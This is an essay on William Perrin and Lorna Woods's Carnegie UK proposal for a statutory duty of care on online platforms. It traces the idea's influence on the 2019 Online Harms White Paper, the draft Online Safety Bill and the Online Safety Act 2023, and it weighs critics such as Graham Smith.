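# William Perrin's influence on the Online Harms White Paper and the UK Online Safety Act 2023

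## The duty of care that Perrin and Woods proposed

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on the safety of social media, search engines and similar services. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to people, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. The Act grew out of the Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, in which the government proposed legislation to place online companies under a statutory duty of care. This duty would require them to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable harm. William Perrin, a former civil servant, and Lorna Woods, a law professor, had been arguing for such a duty since early 2018, in work published by the charity Carnegie UK (then the Carnegie UK Trust).

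### The authors and the road to April 2019

Perrin had worked on technology policy since the 1990s. His work in the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the Department of Trade and Industry also covered the rules for energy, gambling and alcohol licensing. His biography in *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) calls him "a driving force behind the creation of OFCOM". By 2019 he was a trustee of Carnegie UK. Woods, Professor of Internet Law at the University of Essex, had earlier practised as a solicitor in telecoms, media and technology. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, joined them in autumn 2018. Perrin and Woods worked unpaid, though Carnegie eventually bought out some of Woods's time from her university.

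Before the Carnegie project, Perrin and Woods helped the MP Anna Turley with the Malicious Communications (Social Media) Bill in 2016. This was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. It was prompted by abuse of women in public life and did not become law. In October 2017 the government published an Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper, which catalogued online harms without settling on remedies. Perrin and Woods saw a gap, took the idea to Carnegie in January 2018 and began publishing blog posts the next month. They gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee that April, revised the scheme in January 2019 and brought their work together in a single paper in April 2019, just before the White Paper. By then, two parliamentary committees, the Labour Party, the children's charity NSPCC and the Children's Commissioner had backed some form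 of statutory duty of care.

### What the duty would require

Woods and Perrin took the wording of the duty in their April 2019 paper from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers almost every British workplace. Section 2 of that Act makes each employer responsible, "so far as is reasonably practicable", for the health, safety and welfare of employees at work. The Act lays down few detailed rules, so the employer assesses the risks and chooses the precautions, and a regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, checks the result. Woods and Perrin replaced the employer with a "qualifying operator". The first limb of their draft duty would require it to ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that its users "are free from harm arising from its operation or use".

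The qualification makes "free from harm" much less absolute than it sounds. In health and safety law, an employer has done enough if the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and an employer does not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. A platform would therefore not breach the law merely because someone came to harm on it. The regulator would ask whether the company had taken sufficient care.

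The second limb protects people who do not use the service. Woods and Perrin give the example of a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to protect outsiders whom their business may affect, such as passers-by, though less fully than the Act protects employees. The proposal likewise gives non-users less protection than users. An operator would have to run its business so that non-users "are not appreciably harmed", again so far as is reasonably practicable.

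The phrase "duty of care" comes from the law of negligence, where a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage that was not too remote. Courts rarely hold a defendant liable for what a third party did, and they are reluctant to compensate mental injury that is not a recognised psychiatric illness. Either obstacle would probably defeat most claims over abuse on social media. A statute can instead name the harms and create the duty itself. Because a regulator looks at the general level of risk, nobody has to prove that a particular post injured a particular person.

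Woods and Perrin wanted systemic regulation, meaning regulation of how a service is designed and run. Their duty therefore differs from the liability of a publisher, which answers for each item it prints. They thought the long argument over whether platforms are "really" publishers was fruitless, since no one can regulate content item by item at that scale. They later wrote in *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care* (2021) that the platform would carry no liability for individual items. The EU's e-Commerce Directive, which then bound the UK, exempted companies that host other people's content from publisher's liability as long as they promptly removed illegal material once they knew of it, a regime known as notice and takedown. A company that simply waited for users' reports would still fall short of the duty of care.

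Woods and Perrin also argued that their approach was compatible with the directive, whose immunity concerns liability for stored information and so leaves room for rules about how the platform itself functions. One of the directive's recitals mentions duties of care on hosts, but only for detecting and preventing illegal activities, and the duty they proposed went well beyond those.

### Why companies should carry it

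Woods and Perrin start from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation in 1999 that computer code acts as the architecture of the online world, permitting some behaviour, making some easier and ruling some out. A company writes that code, drafts the terms of service and decides how much to spend on enforcing them, and none of these choices is neutral. Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, said in 2017 that the thinking behind such products was how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Woods and Perrin claim only that design nudges people, not that it determines what they do.

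Perrin and Woods then argue that whoever creates and manages an online environment should be responsible for the risks they could reasonably have foreseen when designing it. Their argument is economic. If a service is cheap to run because other people bear the costs of the abuse and fraud on it, the company is in effect receiving a subsidy. A duty of care returns those costs to the company, on the principle that the polluter pays. Their case depends on this step more than any other. How much of the harm counts as the company's pollution is open to dispute, because a company can shape the setting in which people talk without being the author of what they say.

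Woods and Perrin also had to answer the complaint that nobody had proved social media to be harmful. They conceded that most research showed correlation rather than cause. But they expected proof to arrive late, if at all, because companies may change their software more than once a day, outside researchers cannot see enough of what users see, and long randomised trials are nearly impossible without the company's help. They therefore turned to a version of the precautionary principle that a UK government group on risk assessment had developed after the public health scares of the 1990s. It applies when there is good reason to believe that harmful effects may occur and the science is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence. The group meant it as an alternative to prohibition, since it lets a risky activity go ahead while the operator manages the risk. Woods and Perrin told companies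 to welcome it as protection against politicians who ban things in a panic.

In the scheme, the principle is used only to justify regulating at all and to guide the regulator in deciding what counts as a harm. A company's own obligations depend on what is foreseeable and reasonable. Woods and Perrin also stretch the principle somewhat. The government group wrote of threats to human, animal or plant health and to the environment. Those categories fit the effect of screens on children's mental health fairly well, but Woods and Perrin's list of harms also includes fraud and damage to democracy.

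### The harm reduction cycle

Such a general duty gives companies little practical guidance, so Woods and Perrin proposed a repeated process that they called the harm reduction cycle and likened to pollution control.

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring harm, covering its scope, quantity and impact, and consults the companies and the public on it.
2. Each company measures harm on its own service, adapting the template where it must, and publishes the results as a baseline.
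3. The company publishes an action plan that sets out what it has already changed, what it will change, how long that should take and what effect it forecasts. Users, victims and campaign groups comment. The regulator says whether the plan is good enough.
4. The company carries out the plan and, after an interval that the regulator sets, measures again.

If harm has fallen, the company makes a new plan that builds on what worked. If harm has risen or stayed level, it must plan again, and the regulator may conclude that the company is failing in its duty and move to enforcement. The second measurement may also reveal new harms, which go into the next round. Over time, the companies would use what they had learned to write codes of practice for the regulator to endorse. These codes would set out steps that meet the duty.

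Companies would take statistical samples of what the paper calls "artefacts". These are types of content, and features such as a recommendation algorithm, that the regulator's code treats as likely to cause harm or that the company could have foreseen would do so. Woods and Perrin did not want anyone to measure the effect of a service on each user or to monitor all use constantly. Sampling makes the cycle workable, but a falling count means only that a service contains less of what the code lists. Whether people are better off depends on how good the list is.

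The cycle was one part of a wider system of risk-based regulation, in which each company would assess the risks of its own service and act in proportion to them. A general service open to children would need a very low tolerance for harmful behaviour, while a forum for adults who had agreed on their own rules could allow aggressive but legal argument. Companies would also review new features for risk before launch, an approach known as safety by design.

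### Harms, size, regulator and penalties

Woods and Perrin proposed that Parliament name the main types of harm and leave the list open. Their list included threats and hate crime (extended to misogyny), economic harm, harm to national security, emotional harm, harm to young people, and harm to justice and democracy. Much of this is already criminal, but they did not want to limit the duty to crimes. Emotional harm would count even if it fell short of psychiatric injury, with some wording to exclude ordinary annoyance.

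The first proposals covered only services with more than about a million UK users. Woods and Perrin (2019) dropped this threshold in their January revision, *Internet Harm Reduction*, after people told them that terrible things happen to children on small networks too. They noted that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow hygiene rules. The regulator would instead expect less of small firms where the risks were low. The revision also covered messaging services with large or public groups, and left open whether to include search engines.

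In May 2018 Perrin and Woods said in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* that people could sue under the duty if they could show a systemic failing. By January 2019 they opposed this, arguing that few people could afford to sue a large platform with so little legal aid available, and that lawsuits running alongside regulation would complicate matters for companies and courts. They instead proposed super-complaints, in which designated bodies such as charities bring a systemic problem to the regulator. Existing rights to sue, such as for defamation, would remain.

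Woods and Perrin wanted Ofcom to be the regulator because a new body would take too long to set up. Ofcom itself had taken three years to go from first proposal to opening in December 2003, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices. It also had long experience of judging harm in broadcasting and was independent of ministers, which they thought essential wherever the state's actions might affect speech. Under their proposal, Ofcom could fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual global turnover, whichever was higher, as under data protection law. They were wary of blocking whole services, because that silences users who have done nothing wrong.

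All this, they guessed, would fit into a bill of six sections and about thirty clauses.

### Graham Smith's objection

The most thorough early criticism came from Graham Smith, an internet lawyer who writes the Cyberleagle blog. Perrin and Woods had compared a social network to "an office, bar, or theme park", whose owner must keep visitors safe. In *Take care with that social media duty of care*, Smith (2018) reviewed the law on such places and found that it protects people from personal injury and damage to property. It seldom holds an occupier liable for what one visitor does to another, and never for what visitors say to each other.

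The cases Smith cites support his argument. Reading Football Club was liable to a policeman whom visiting fans had injured with lumps of concrete, but the fans had broken the concrete off crumbling terraces, and much the same had happened at the ground less than four months before. When one guest at a members' club stabbed two others, the Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty but had not breached it. A theme park must maintain its rides but has no duty to check what visitors say to one another. Smith wrote that treating users' words as a cost that the platform generates is like confusing the sparks from a locomotive with the conversation in the carriages.

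Smith thought the looseness of the analogy mattered because speech behaves differently from physical structures. A platform would have to predict how words might affect strangers, and the lower the threshold of harm, the more legitimate speech it would suppress to be safe. Precaution that makes sense against pollution becomes prior restraint when applied to speech, suppressing words before any court has judged them. He accepted that grooming and intimidation are safety matters even when committed in words, and that some duties, such as providing an emergency button, need not involve screening what users write.

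Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2019 paper, which relies more on the comparison with a workplace than on the one with a theme park. Employers owe their staff a duty that extends to "welfare", and Woods and Perrin compare the contract between employer and employee to a platform's terms of service. Smith had anticipated this comparison. He pointed out that the 1974 Act protects outsiders only for health and safety, and that a platform's users resemble visitors more than staff. He seems right on that narrow point. Still, Parliament can create a duty that has no exact precedent, and Woods and Perrin said they wanted a statute because the common law did not reach far enough. Smith replied that this assumes a duty of care suits these wider harms, which is what they had to show.

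Smith added a second objection in March 2019. In *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test*, he argued that people must be able to know in advance which of their words a platform might have to act against, and that a duty built on broad notions of harm would not tell them. Leaving the details to a regulator, in his view, would only move the arbitrary decision elsewhere. Woods and Perrin partly answered this in their April paper, arguing that since 2003 Ofcom had protected television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material", a vaguer task, without much trouble. But that regime binds broadcasters, who have staff to study the code, so it is weaker evidence for how a rule would work when it affects millions of ordinary people posting online.

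In December 2019 Woods addressed the free speech worry in general, without naming Smith's posts, in *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. She divided online communication into four stages (creating content, spreading it, engaging with it and deleting it) and observed that most of the measures a duty of care would encourage come before deletion and don't favour any point of view. If a platform removes its share button, a user can still copy and paste. A user who sees a prompt asking "do you really want to post this?" can still post. She added that freedom of speech does not include a right to the largest possible audience. Takedown would be a last resort, though appropriate in some cases, such as images of child sexual abuse. Human rights law would permit a measure that interfered with speech if the measure had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary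 in a democratic society.

This answers the charge of prior restraint well if companies respond by redesigning their services, but less well if they respond with filters. Woods accepts that filters which block material before it appears are more intrusive than later removal, and that the law then in force did not allow general monitoring. She says less about vagueness, and Smith did not drop the argument. In a passage on the later draft Bill that he reprinted in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill* (2023), he objected that the Bill treated merely providing a place to speak as inherently risky.

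### From White Paper to Act

The government published the White Paper on 8 April 2019 and consulted on it until 1 July. The Queen's Speech of 19 December 2019 promised legislation, as the University of Essex noted in *Draft internet safety bill published* (2019), its announcement of Carnegie UK's own draft bill. Ministers published an initial response to the consultation in February 2020, which SCL's *Online Harms Deconstructed* (2020) called "half-finished", and a full response that December. They published the draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and a Joint Committee of MPs and peers reported on it on 14 December 2021. The government introduced the Bill in March 2022, and it received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023.

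## What the 2019 White Paper took from the proposal

In Britain, a White Paper sets out policy that the government intends to make law, while a Green Paper only invites discussion. The *Online Harms White Paper*, from the culture department (DCMS) and the Home Office, had elements of both. It committed ministers to a statutory duty of care on online companies, but it also consulted on eighteen questions, including what sort of body should enforce the duty.

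### The common ground

Ministers and the Carnegie authors were close on the central idea. The table compares the two schemes where they overlap and gives the White Paper's paragraph numbers.

| Feature | The April 2019 proposal | The White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Keep users free from harm, so far as is reasonably practicable | Take reasonable steps to keep users safe (3.1); do what is "reasonably practicable" (5.7) |
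| People who do not use the service | A weaker duty not to harm them appreciably | Prevent harm to them that results directly from activity on the service (3.3) |
| Proportionality | More care from riskier services, less from small, low-risk firms | Action in proportion to the severity and scale of the harm, allowing for the company's size and resources and its users' ages (3.4) |
| Foreseeability | Only reasonably foreseeable harm | The regulator considers whether the harm was foreseeable (5.6) |
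| List of harms | Open | Open (2.2) |
| Enforcement | An independent regulator, preferably Ofcom | An independent regulator, not yet chosen (3.2, 5.15) |
| Super-complaints | Yes | A question for consultation (3.27) |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because many British regulators are independent and have to act proportionately. The phrase "reasonably practicable" is stronger evidence. The UK Government described it as "a test that has underpinned the success of health and safety legislation", the same body of law from which Woods and Perrin had taken their wording. Both texts also use the sharing of intimate images without consent as an example of harm to non-users, but that example is obvious, and Woods and Perrin had originally covered only users.

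The two schemes also share a view of liability. The UK Government declined to treat platforms as publishers because they would then have to check every item before upload. It added in paragraph 6.16 that liability for illegal content does not encourage "systemic improvements in governance and risk management processes". Woods and Perrin made nearly the same argument for regulating the system rather than individual posts.

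The White Paper left out the harm reduction cycle, which would have required companies to set a baseline, publish a plan and then measure again. Instead, the regulator could demand annual reports on how common harmful content was and what companies were doing about it, and companies would regularly review their efforts.

The government did not adopt the precautionary principle as a basis for the regime. It promised that the regulator would "not impose new requirements where there is no evidence of harm", and it put off any rules on screen time until research had produced more evidence. Woods and Perrin also wanted some evidence before the regulator acted, but they did not require proof.

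### Harms, codes and ministers

Woods and Perrin had wanted Parliament to name a few broad types of harm and leave the detail to the regulator. The White Paper instead listed 23 harms in three groups. Thirteen had a clear definition, such as terrorist content, hate crime and revenge pornography. Eight had a less clear one, including disinformation, trolling and intimidation. The other two concerned children's exposure to legal material, such as pornography and dating apps. Companies would face stricter and more specific requirements for clearly illegal harms than for legal but harmful content.

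The White Paper outlined what the regulator might put into codes of practice for eleven types of content or behaviour, from child sexual exploitation to interference with legal proceedings. A company could depart from a code if it satisfied the regulator that its own method would work at least as well. The regulator would not normally allow this for terrorism or child sexual exploitation. The Home Secretary could also direct the regulator on what the codes for those two subjects should contain, and would have to approve them before they took effect. Woods and Perrin had wanted the regulator to be independent of ministers.

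The government also excluded all harms to organisations, and harms from data protection breaches, hacking and the dark web, because it thought other laws and programmes dealt with them. Woods and Perrin had put fraud and counterfeiting among their main types of harm, and in June 2019 they complained that the government had explicitly ruled out economic harm. The White Paper's exclusion was narrower than that, since it covered harm to organisations, not individuals, and the list of harms was left open. But the 23 harms listed did not include fraud against individuals, so few companies would have read the White Paper as an instruction to tackle scams.

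### The loose floorboard

On the day the White Paper was published, Woods and Perrin welcomed it as "a powerful, systems-based proposal" in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). Ten weeks later, they were less sure that it was systems-based. In *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), their response of 18 June, Woods, Perrin and Walsh still welcomed the document but doubted that the government had worked out what its duty of care meant.

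Their main complaint was that the government had not made clear why platforms should be responsible. The reason affects what a company has to do. A platform should change its design if it is responsible because that design influences what people post and see, but should find and remove harmful material if it is responsible because it hosts that material.

The White Paper allowed both readings. The government wanted companies to answer for "the impacts of their platforms and products on their users", but, as Woods and colleagues pointed out, this could simply refer to the effects of other people's content. Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, leaned towards the second reading when he announced the duty in the Commons, saying companies would have to do what was reasonable "to prevent harmful material from reaching those users" (Hansard, *Online Harms White Paper*, 2019).

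Woods and colleagues also found an "undue emphasis on notice and take down processes" in the codes, and the government's lists largely support this. Eight of the eleven lists mention making services safe by design, but usually as one item among many about identifying content, handling reports, removing material and hearing appeals. The disinformation list is an exception, because several of its items concern how prominently a platform shows disputed claims and reliable news.

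Perrin and his co-authors also worried about filters. The government had ruled out general monitoring and argued for specific monitoring only where national security or children's physical safety was at stake. But the White Paper's lists for violent content and hate crime also referred to material that companies should "proactively identify", and the hate crime list included some content that might be legal.

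Organising codes by content also creates a practical problem, because a company has to decide which category something falls into before it knows which code applies. Woods and colleagues compared this with an employer who sees a floorboard sticking up and gets it fixed, without wondering whether someone will break a leg or just twist an ankle. A systemic duty requires the same of a platform. If a service lets any adult message any child, this could lead to grooming, bullying or intimidation, which the government listed as different harms. The company should deal with the feature without waiting to find out which one occurs.

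The floorboard example works well for a feature like that, but it helps less with the harms people argue about. Everyone agrees that a fall is bad, and nobody has a use for a loose floorboard. A share button spreads true reports as well as false rumours, so someone has to decide which of its effects count as harm before a company can treat it as a hazard. Woods and colleagues wrote of a risk of "relevant harm", and most of the difficulty is in deciding which harms are relevant.

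Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), its full answer to the consultation, proposed starting with risk assessment. Each company would assess the risks of its service, share the result with the regulator and base its plans on it. The codes would follow from that process. The Trust objected that the White Paper did not mention a thorough assessment of this kind. The objection is right but a little harsh, since the government did expect each company to "build an understanding of the risk associated with its service(s)". The White Paper left out an assessment that the regulator could read and criticise.

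The explanatory notes to Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, from December 2019, give an idea of what the authors would have put in place of the eleven codes. Ofcom would write six on general matters:

- how to assess risk
- transparency
- risky design features and nudges
- the ways users find content, such as algorithmic sorting and auto-play
- tools that let users protect themselves
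- disclosure and complaints

Only child sexual exploitation and national security would get codes about particular kinds of content. Ofcom would have to consult the Home Secretary but would not have to follow the Home Secretary's wishes.

Wright had already addressed part of the criticism before the June response. On 8 May he told the DCMS Committee, the MPs who scrutinise his department, that the government was not imposing a duty to comply with the codes. As Woods and colleagues quote him, the message to companies was "You have a duty to comply with that duty of care", and the regulator would hold them to account for it. The White Paper is consistent with this, since companies would have to meet the duty even where no code existed. But it also set "a strong expectation" that they would follow the codes, and they would have to justify any departure. A cautious company would probably have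 started with the codes and seldom looked beyond them.

Because of Wright's evidence and reassurances from DCMS officials, Carnegie UK Trust accepted that ministers had intended a systemic duty. It urged Wright to say so in a speech or statement soon after the consultation closed. Free speech groups, including the Open Rights Group and Article 19, had read the White Paper as a plan to make companies remove content, and Woods and colleagues thought the government had left itself open to that criticism.

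### Whose idea was it?

The online text of the White Paper does not name Carnegie UK, Woods or Perrin, and it credits no one else with the duty of care. The UK Government thanked the DCMS Committee for its inquiry into disinformation, gave the charity 5Rights its own box and cited NSPCC figures on sexting, but did not mention the NSPCC's proposal for regulation. In the opening Commons exchanges recorded in Hansard, Wright and Labour's Tom Watson praised the DCMS Committee's work, and its chair, Damian Collins, thanked Wright for accepting so many of its recommendations. None of them mentioned Carnegie. Watson said Labour had already committed to a legal duty of care. These omissions do not rule out influence, since ministers have little reason to say where they found an idea.

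Most direct claims of influence come from Carnegie itself, and they became stronger over time. On 8 April 2019 Carnegie UK Trust listed bodies that had recommended a duty of care since Woods and Perrin published theirs, including the Lords Communications Committee, the Commons Science and Technology Committee and the UK's Chief Medical Officers. It said that each had proposed a slightly different version, as had the government. By June it claimed to have influenced these bodies. In later written evidence to Parliament, it said the two committees "both endorsed the Carnegie model". The April statement is the safest to rely on, because the Trust claimed only that the recommendations came after the proposal and differed in detail. The University of Essex, which employs Woods, has much the same interest as Carnegie in the proposal being seen as influential.

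The evidence of influence is stronger for the Lords committee. Woods mentioned the project when she gave evidence on 24 April 2018, and the chair asked her for a note about it. She and Perrin sent a summary and a full first draft (Woods and Perrin 2018). The committee therefore had their proposal before it endorsed a duty of care early the next year. Graham Smith's criticism is also useful evidence because he opposed the idea. He directed it at Perrin and Woods in 2018, so people outside Carnegie already associated the duty of care with them before ministers took it up.

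There is less evidence of contact with the officials who wrote the White Paper. Woods and Perrin say they met politicians, regulators, companies and campaign groups in the second half of 2018. The meetings with DCMS officials that Carnegie describes took place after publication.

Parts of the White Paper had other sources. The Conservative manifesto of May 2017 proposed measures against online harms, including a code of practice for social media, and the Green Paper that October listed the harms. These documents largely explain why the government acted and why its list of harms was so broad. They do not explain the duty of care, because the Green Paper, as the UK Government described it, "focused on a voluntary approach".

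Ministers announced in May 2018 that they would introduce new laws. Woods and Perrin had begun publishing only three months earlier, so they probably deserve little credit for the decision to legislate. On scope, the government influenced Woods and Perrin. After it promised to cover the full range of online harms, people asked the pair why their scheme was narrower, and this helped persuade them to drop their threshold of a million users.

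The NSPCC, Labour and a long campaign in the *Daily Telegraph* all helped to build support for a duty of care. It is unclear how far the NSPCC was a separate source of the idea. Woods and Perrin say the charity based its model, which it developed with the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, on theirs. This is their account, not the NSPCC's, but if it is correct, the charity brought their idea to a wider public.

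The term "duty of care" was also in use elsewhere. The European Commission's September 2018 proposal on terrorist content would have introduced duties of care for hosting companies, and the UK Government noted the similarity to its own plans. The legal scholar Marcelo Thompson had published an academic proposal on the responsibilities of internet intermediaries in 2016, but the White Paper does not cite him, and publishing earlier is not in itself evidence of influence.

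Woods and Perrin's scheme would naturally lead a government to the "reasonably practicable" test from health and safety law, whereas a manifesto promise, a newspaper campaign or a European draft on terrorism would not. Their 2018 note to the Lords had already cited employers' duties to their staff. This is good circumstantial evidence that the legal form of the duty came from them, either directly or through the committees and charities that took it up. The evidence for their influence on the list of harms and the codes is much weaker, because the government departed from their advice on both.

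### The choice of Ofcom

In April 2019 the UK Government had not decided whether to create a new regulator or use an existing one. A new regulator would have a clear remit but would be slower and more expensive to set up. The Government named Ofcom only as "a strong candidate" to regulate until a new body was ready. Woods and colleagues thought ministers had not justified leaving the question open. They argued that a new body would need years to earn the respect of the largest companies, whereas Ofcom had long dealt with some of the world's biggest media groups. If ministers chose a regulator at once, it could also start work in "shadow" form, preparing codes with companies and campaigners before the law passed.

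The Commons Science and Technology Committee had also recommended Ofcom as the regulator, to be in place with powers by October 2019. The government said in its initial response to the consultation, in February 2020, that it was minded to appoint Ofcom, and it confirmed the choice in its full response that December.

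## From one general duty to many specific duties

In December 2019, while ministers were still considering replies to the White Paper, Woods, Perrin and Walsh wrote a bill to show that a general duty of care could fit into a short law. Carnegie UK Trust published the bill, which had 20 sections and about 60 clauses. That was twice as many clauses as Woods and Perrin had guessed, but the bill was still short because it mostly added to the Communications Act 2003, which already gave Ofcom most of its powers and procedures.

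Section 2 contained the duty, in almost the same words as the April paper. The harms listed beneath it were only examples, so a company could not escape the duty by showing that a harm was not listed. Every company would have to assess the risks from its service "or any elements of it", and review the assessment whenever something significant changed. The assessment had to be "suitable and sufficient", wording taken from workplace regulations of 1999. The company would also have to test the service, take technical and organisational measures to minimise the risks, and be open about them with Ofcom and the public.

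Part of this is adapted from the data protection rule of privacy by design, and part from section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which binds people who design or make things for use at work. The government had already confirmed to Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, that section 6 covered "artificial intelligence and machine learning software" in the workplace. Applying similar rules to the software behind a social network was therefore a smaller change than it sounds.

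Under Carnegie's bill, Ofcom's codes of practice would normally be guidance. A company could depart from a code if its circumstances called for it, and Ofcom would consider the company's use of the codes when deciding on enforcement. Ofcom could also send a code to Parliament, which would make it binding, according to the explanatory notes. The duty itself would apply from the day the law came into force, because Carnegie expected the codes to take years. Until then, companies would have had little guidance beyond the word "reasonably", which was much of what Graham Smith had objected to.

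### Three duties in place of one

The government published its draft Bill on 12 May 2021. It gave services that carry users' posts separate duties instead of a general duty of care. These duties concerned illegal content, content harmful to children and, for Category 1 services only, content harmful to adults, and each required its own risk assessment. Three further duties were meant to counterbalance these by protecting free expression and privacy, content of democratic importance, and journalism. Search engines had a similar set of duties, without the one on content harmful to adults.

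Carnegie UK Trust's *The Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) called this "a systemic approach" and commended ministers and officials for it. It also pointed out that the government had dropped its own White Paper's plan for one overarching duty that would apply differently to different services.

Carnegie UK Trust's main worry was that the draft Bill made a company assess content before considering the design of its service. A duty applied only once content had crossed a threshold. For a child, the company needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a material risk of the content having a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on a child "of ordinary sensibilities". But design is sometimes what makes content harmful. The Trust gave the example of someone who criticised Yorkshire Tea on Twitter after its teabags appeared in a photograph with the politician Rishi Sunak. Yorkshire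 Tea's reply was popular, many people who shared it tagged the critic, and the critic's account was overwhelmed for a time. Probably no single tweet would have met a threshold of harm.

The Trust found a second weakness in the risk assessments, on which everything else depended. The draft Bill set no quality standard for them, and Ofcom seemed to have little power to criticise a bad one. A company had to act in proportion to the risks it found, so it had a reason not to look hard. The White Paper's test of reasonable steps would have been harder to avoid this way because it rested on what a company should have foreseen.

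The Trust wanted the government to keep the three duties but restore a general duty above them. The specific duties would set out how much more a company had to do about particular threats, and the general duty would cover anything that fell between the categories, now or after a change in technology.

### Perrin's evidence

Perrin took this case to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill on 23 September 2021, appearing with three academics. According to the committee's transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), he first praised officials for producing arguably the first national law anywhere to grapple with social media companies in a broad sense, which people had thought impossible four or five years before. He then said that everyone could see gaps in the draft after two or three months, so "armies of lawyers" would find many more in a couple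 of years.

Perrin blamed the gaps on the attempt to specify everything. Britain had tried detailed workplace safety rules under the Factory Acts for 150 years, but they had not worked, because people found ways around them and new dangers arose that no rule covered. He suggested that this failure culminated in the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery waste tip slid onto a school. Britain then introduced a general duty in 1974, which was still in force.

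Perrin was less definite about how to repair the draft Bill. When the chair, Damian Collins, asked whether he wanted an overarching duty as well as the specific ones, he replied "We do not know yet", because Woods was still working on the options. One was to build on clause 61, under which Ofcom would assess risks across the whole industry. He thought the clause was almost broad enough already, but said "the chain is broken" because nothing ensured that Ofcom's broad view of risk would inform the companies' own assessments and then their duties. The other option, which he called tempting and "simplistic", was to delete the middle of the Bill and replace it with one carefully limited duty.

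Baroness Kidron, a member of the Committee, asked whether the draft Bill had become too focused on content. Perrin answered that the government was using content as "a legible proxy" for harm, one that people could easily grasp. He preferred to start from the harm and ask what caused it. If he searched for information about suicide that did not glorify it, and an algorithm classed him as interested and sent him more, the harm would often come from the algorithm's recommendations.

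Edina Harbinja, a media and privacy lawyer at Aston University, opposed the overarching duty. She accepted that platforms needed obligations, but thought the comparison with health and safety law "completely inadequate" because online speech is nothing like tripping on a floor. She also feared that an established legal term would bring unwanted implications from the courts, and suggested plainer wording such as a "duty to take steps". That change would address her concern about the term, but her other objection is harder to answer. She wanted Parliament to decide which lawful speech companies should act on, while Perrin's model relies on trusting the regulator to judge what is harmful.

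Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics supported a single duty because risks to victims "interlink and cross platforms", and a list of separate harms leaves out those connections. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham, agreed in principle but also wanted Ofcom to be able to order the removal of harmful content. Victims of image abuse need the image removed, and a better-designed system in a few years does little for them. Some supporters of the general duty, as well as ministers, therefore pressed for specific rules on content.

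### The Joint Committee's alternative

The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021) published its report on 14 December. According to *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* (Perrin, Woods and Walsh, 2021), the committee's inquiry took little more than three months, with over 230 written submissions and more than 50 witnesses.

The Committee's main proposal on structure was to open the Bill with objectives for Ofcom. Ofcom would have to ensure, among other things, that companies dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks from the "operation and design" of their platforms, gave children more protection than adults and made their systems safe by design. Mandatory codes, including one on safety by design, and minimum standards for risk assessments would follow from these objectives. To address anonymous abuse, the Committee suggested that the safety by design code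 might include tools for spotting a flood of posts aimed at one account, or limits on how quickly a new account could use every feature.

Carnegie had recently recommended a "foundation" duty of care, and Perrin and colleagues said that much of the detail in the report aligned with their intention. But the Committee set general objectives for Ofcom and derived the companies' requirements from them, whereas Carnegie's duty applied directly to companies. The Committee also wanted every code to be binding, which went well beyond Carnegie's bill and beyond Perrin's evidence, in which he had defended letting companies either comply with a code or explain why they had not.

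When ministers introduced the Bill in March 2022, they said in the *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022) that they had incorporated 66 of the Committee's recommendations. Few of these changed the Bill's basic structure.

| The Committee's recommendation | Carnegie's position | The government's answer in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the core objectives at the start of the Bill | Had proposed much the same in November 2021 | Refused; it agreed with the objectives but said the Bill already met them |
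| Set minimum standards for risk assessments | Had proposed that they be "suitable and sufficient" | Partly accepted; the Bill used those words and let Ofcom act on poor assessments |
| Refer to "content and activity", not just content | Wanted to start from harm and systems | Said the Bill already covered both, and added wording to make this clear |
| Make codes binding | Normally guidance, with a route to binding codes | Refused |
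| List the codes in the Bill | Had listed eight in its own bill | Refused, so that Ofcom could combine or divide them |

The UK government argued that building the regime on objectives would give Ofcom "unprecedented power", leave companies unsure what the law required, and lead to more legal challenges and delay. This is the best argument against a general duty, and it is much the same as Smith's. But the government's own structure also left companies uncertain, because they would have to wait for regulations to learn which category they fell into and for Ofcom's codes to learn what they were expected to do. Under Carnegie's bill, companies would have known that the duty applied to them, but not how much they had to do to meet it.

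In *The Online Safety Bill* (2022), published that same month, Carnegie found the approach "more clearly systems-based" but said the Bill "remains too complex". It welcomed the stronger risk assessments and the extension of the safety duties to how a service was operated and used. It criticised the way ministers had bolted on new sections about pornography, user verification and fraudulent advertising, and the placement of the safety objectives in a schedule near the back. It also noted that the illegal content duty still contained two different ideas. One clause required companies to manage the risks they had found, and the next required them to take content down and keep it from spreading. Carnegie feared that companies would attend mostly to the second.

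### The Act as passed

The Lords added a purpose clause to the start of the Bill in July 2023, sixteen months after ministers had refused to begin it with a statement of its objectives. Section 1 of the Online Safety Act 2023 states that the duties on companies aim to ensure that services are "safe by design", give children a higher standard of protection than adults, protect free expression and privacy, and are transparent and accountable. Much of this resembles the Joint Committee's list. Section 1 can guide Ofcom and the courts in reading the rest of the Act, but it places no duty on anyone, so Ofcom cannot fine a company for breaching it.

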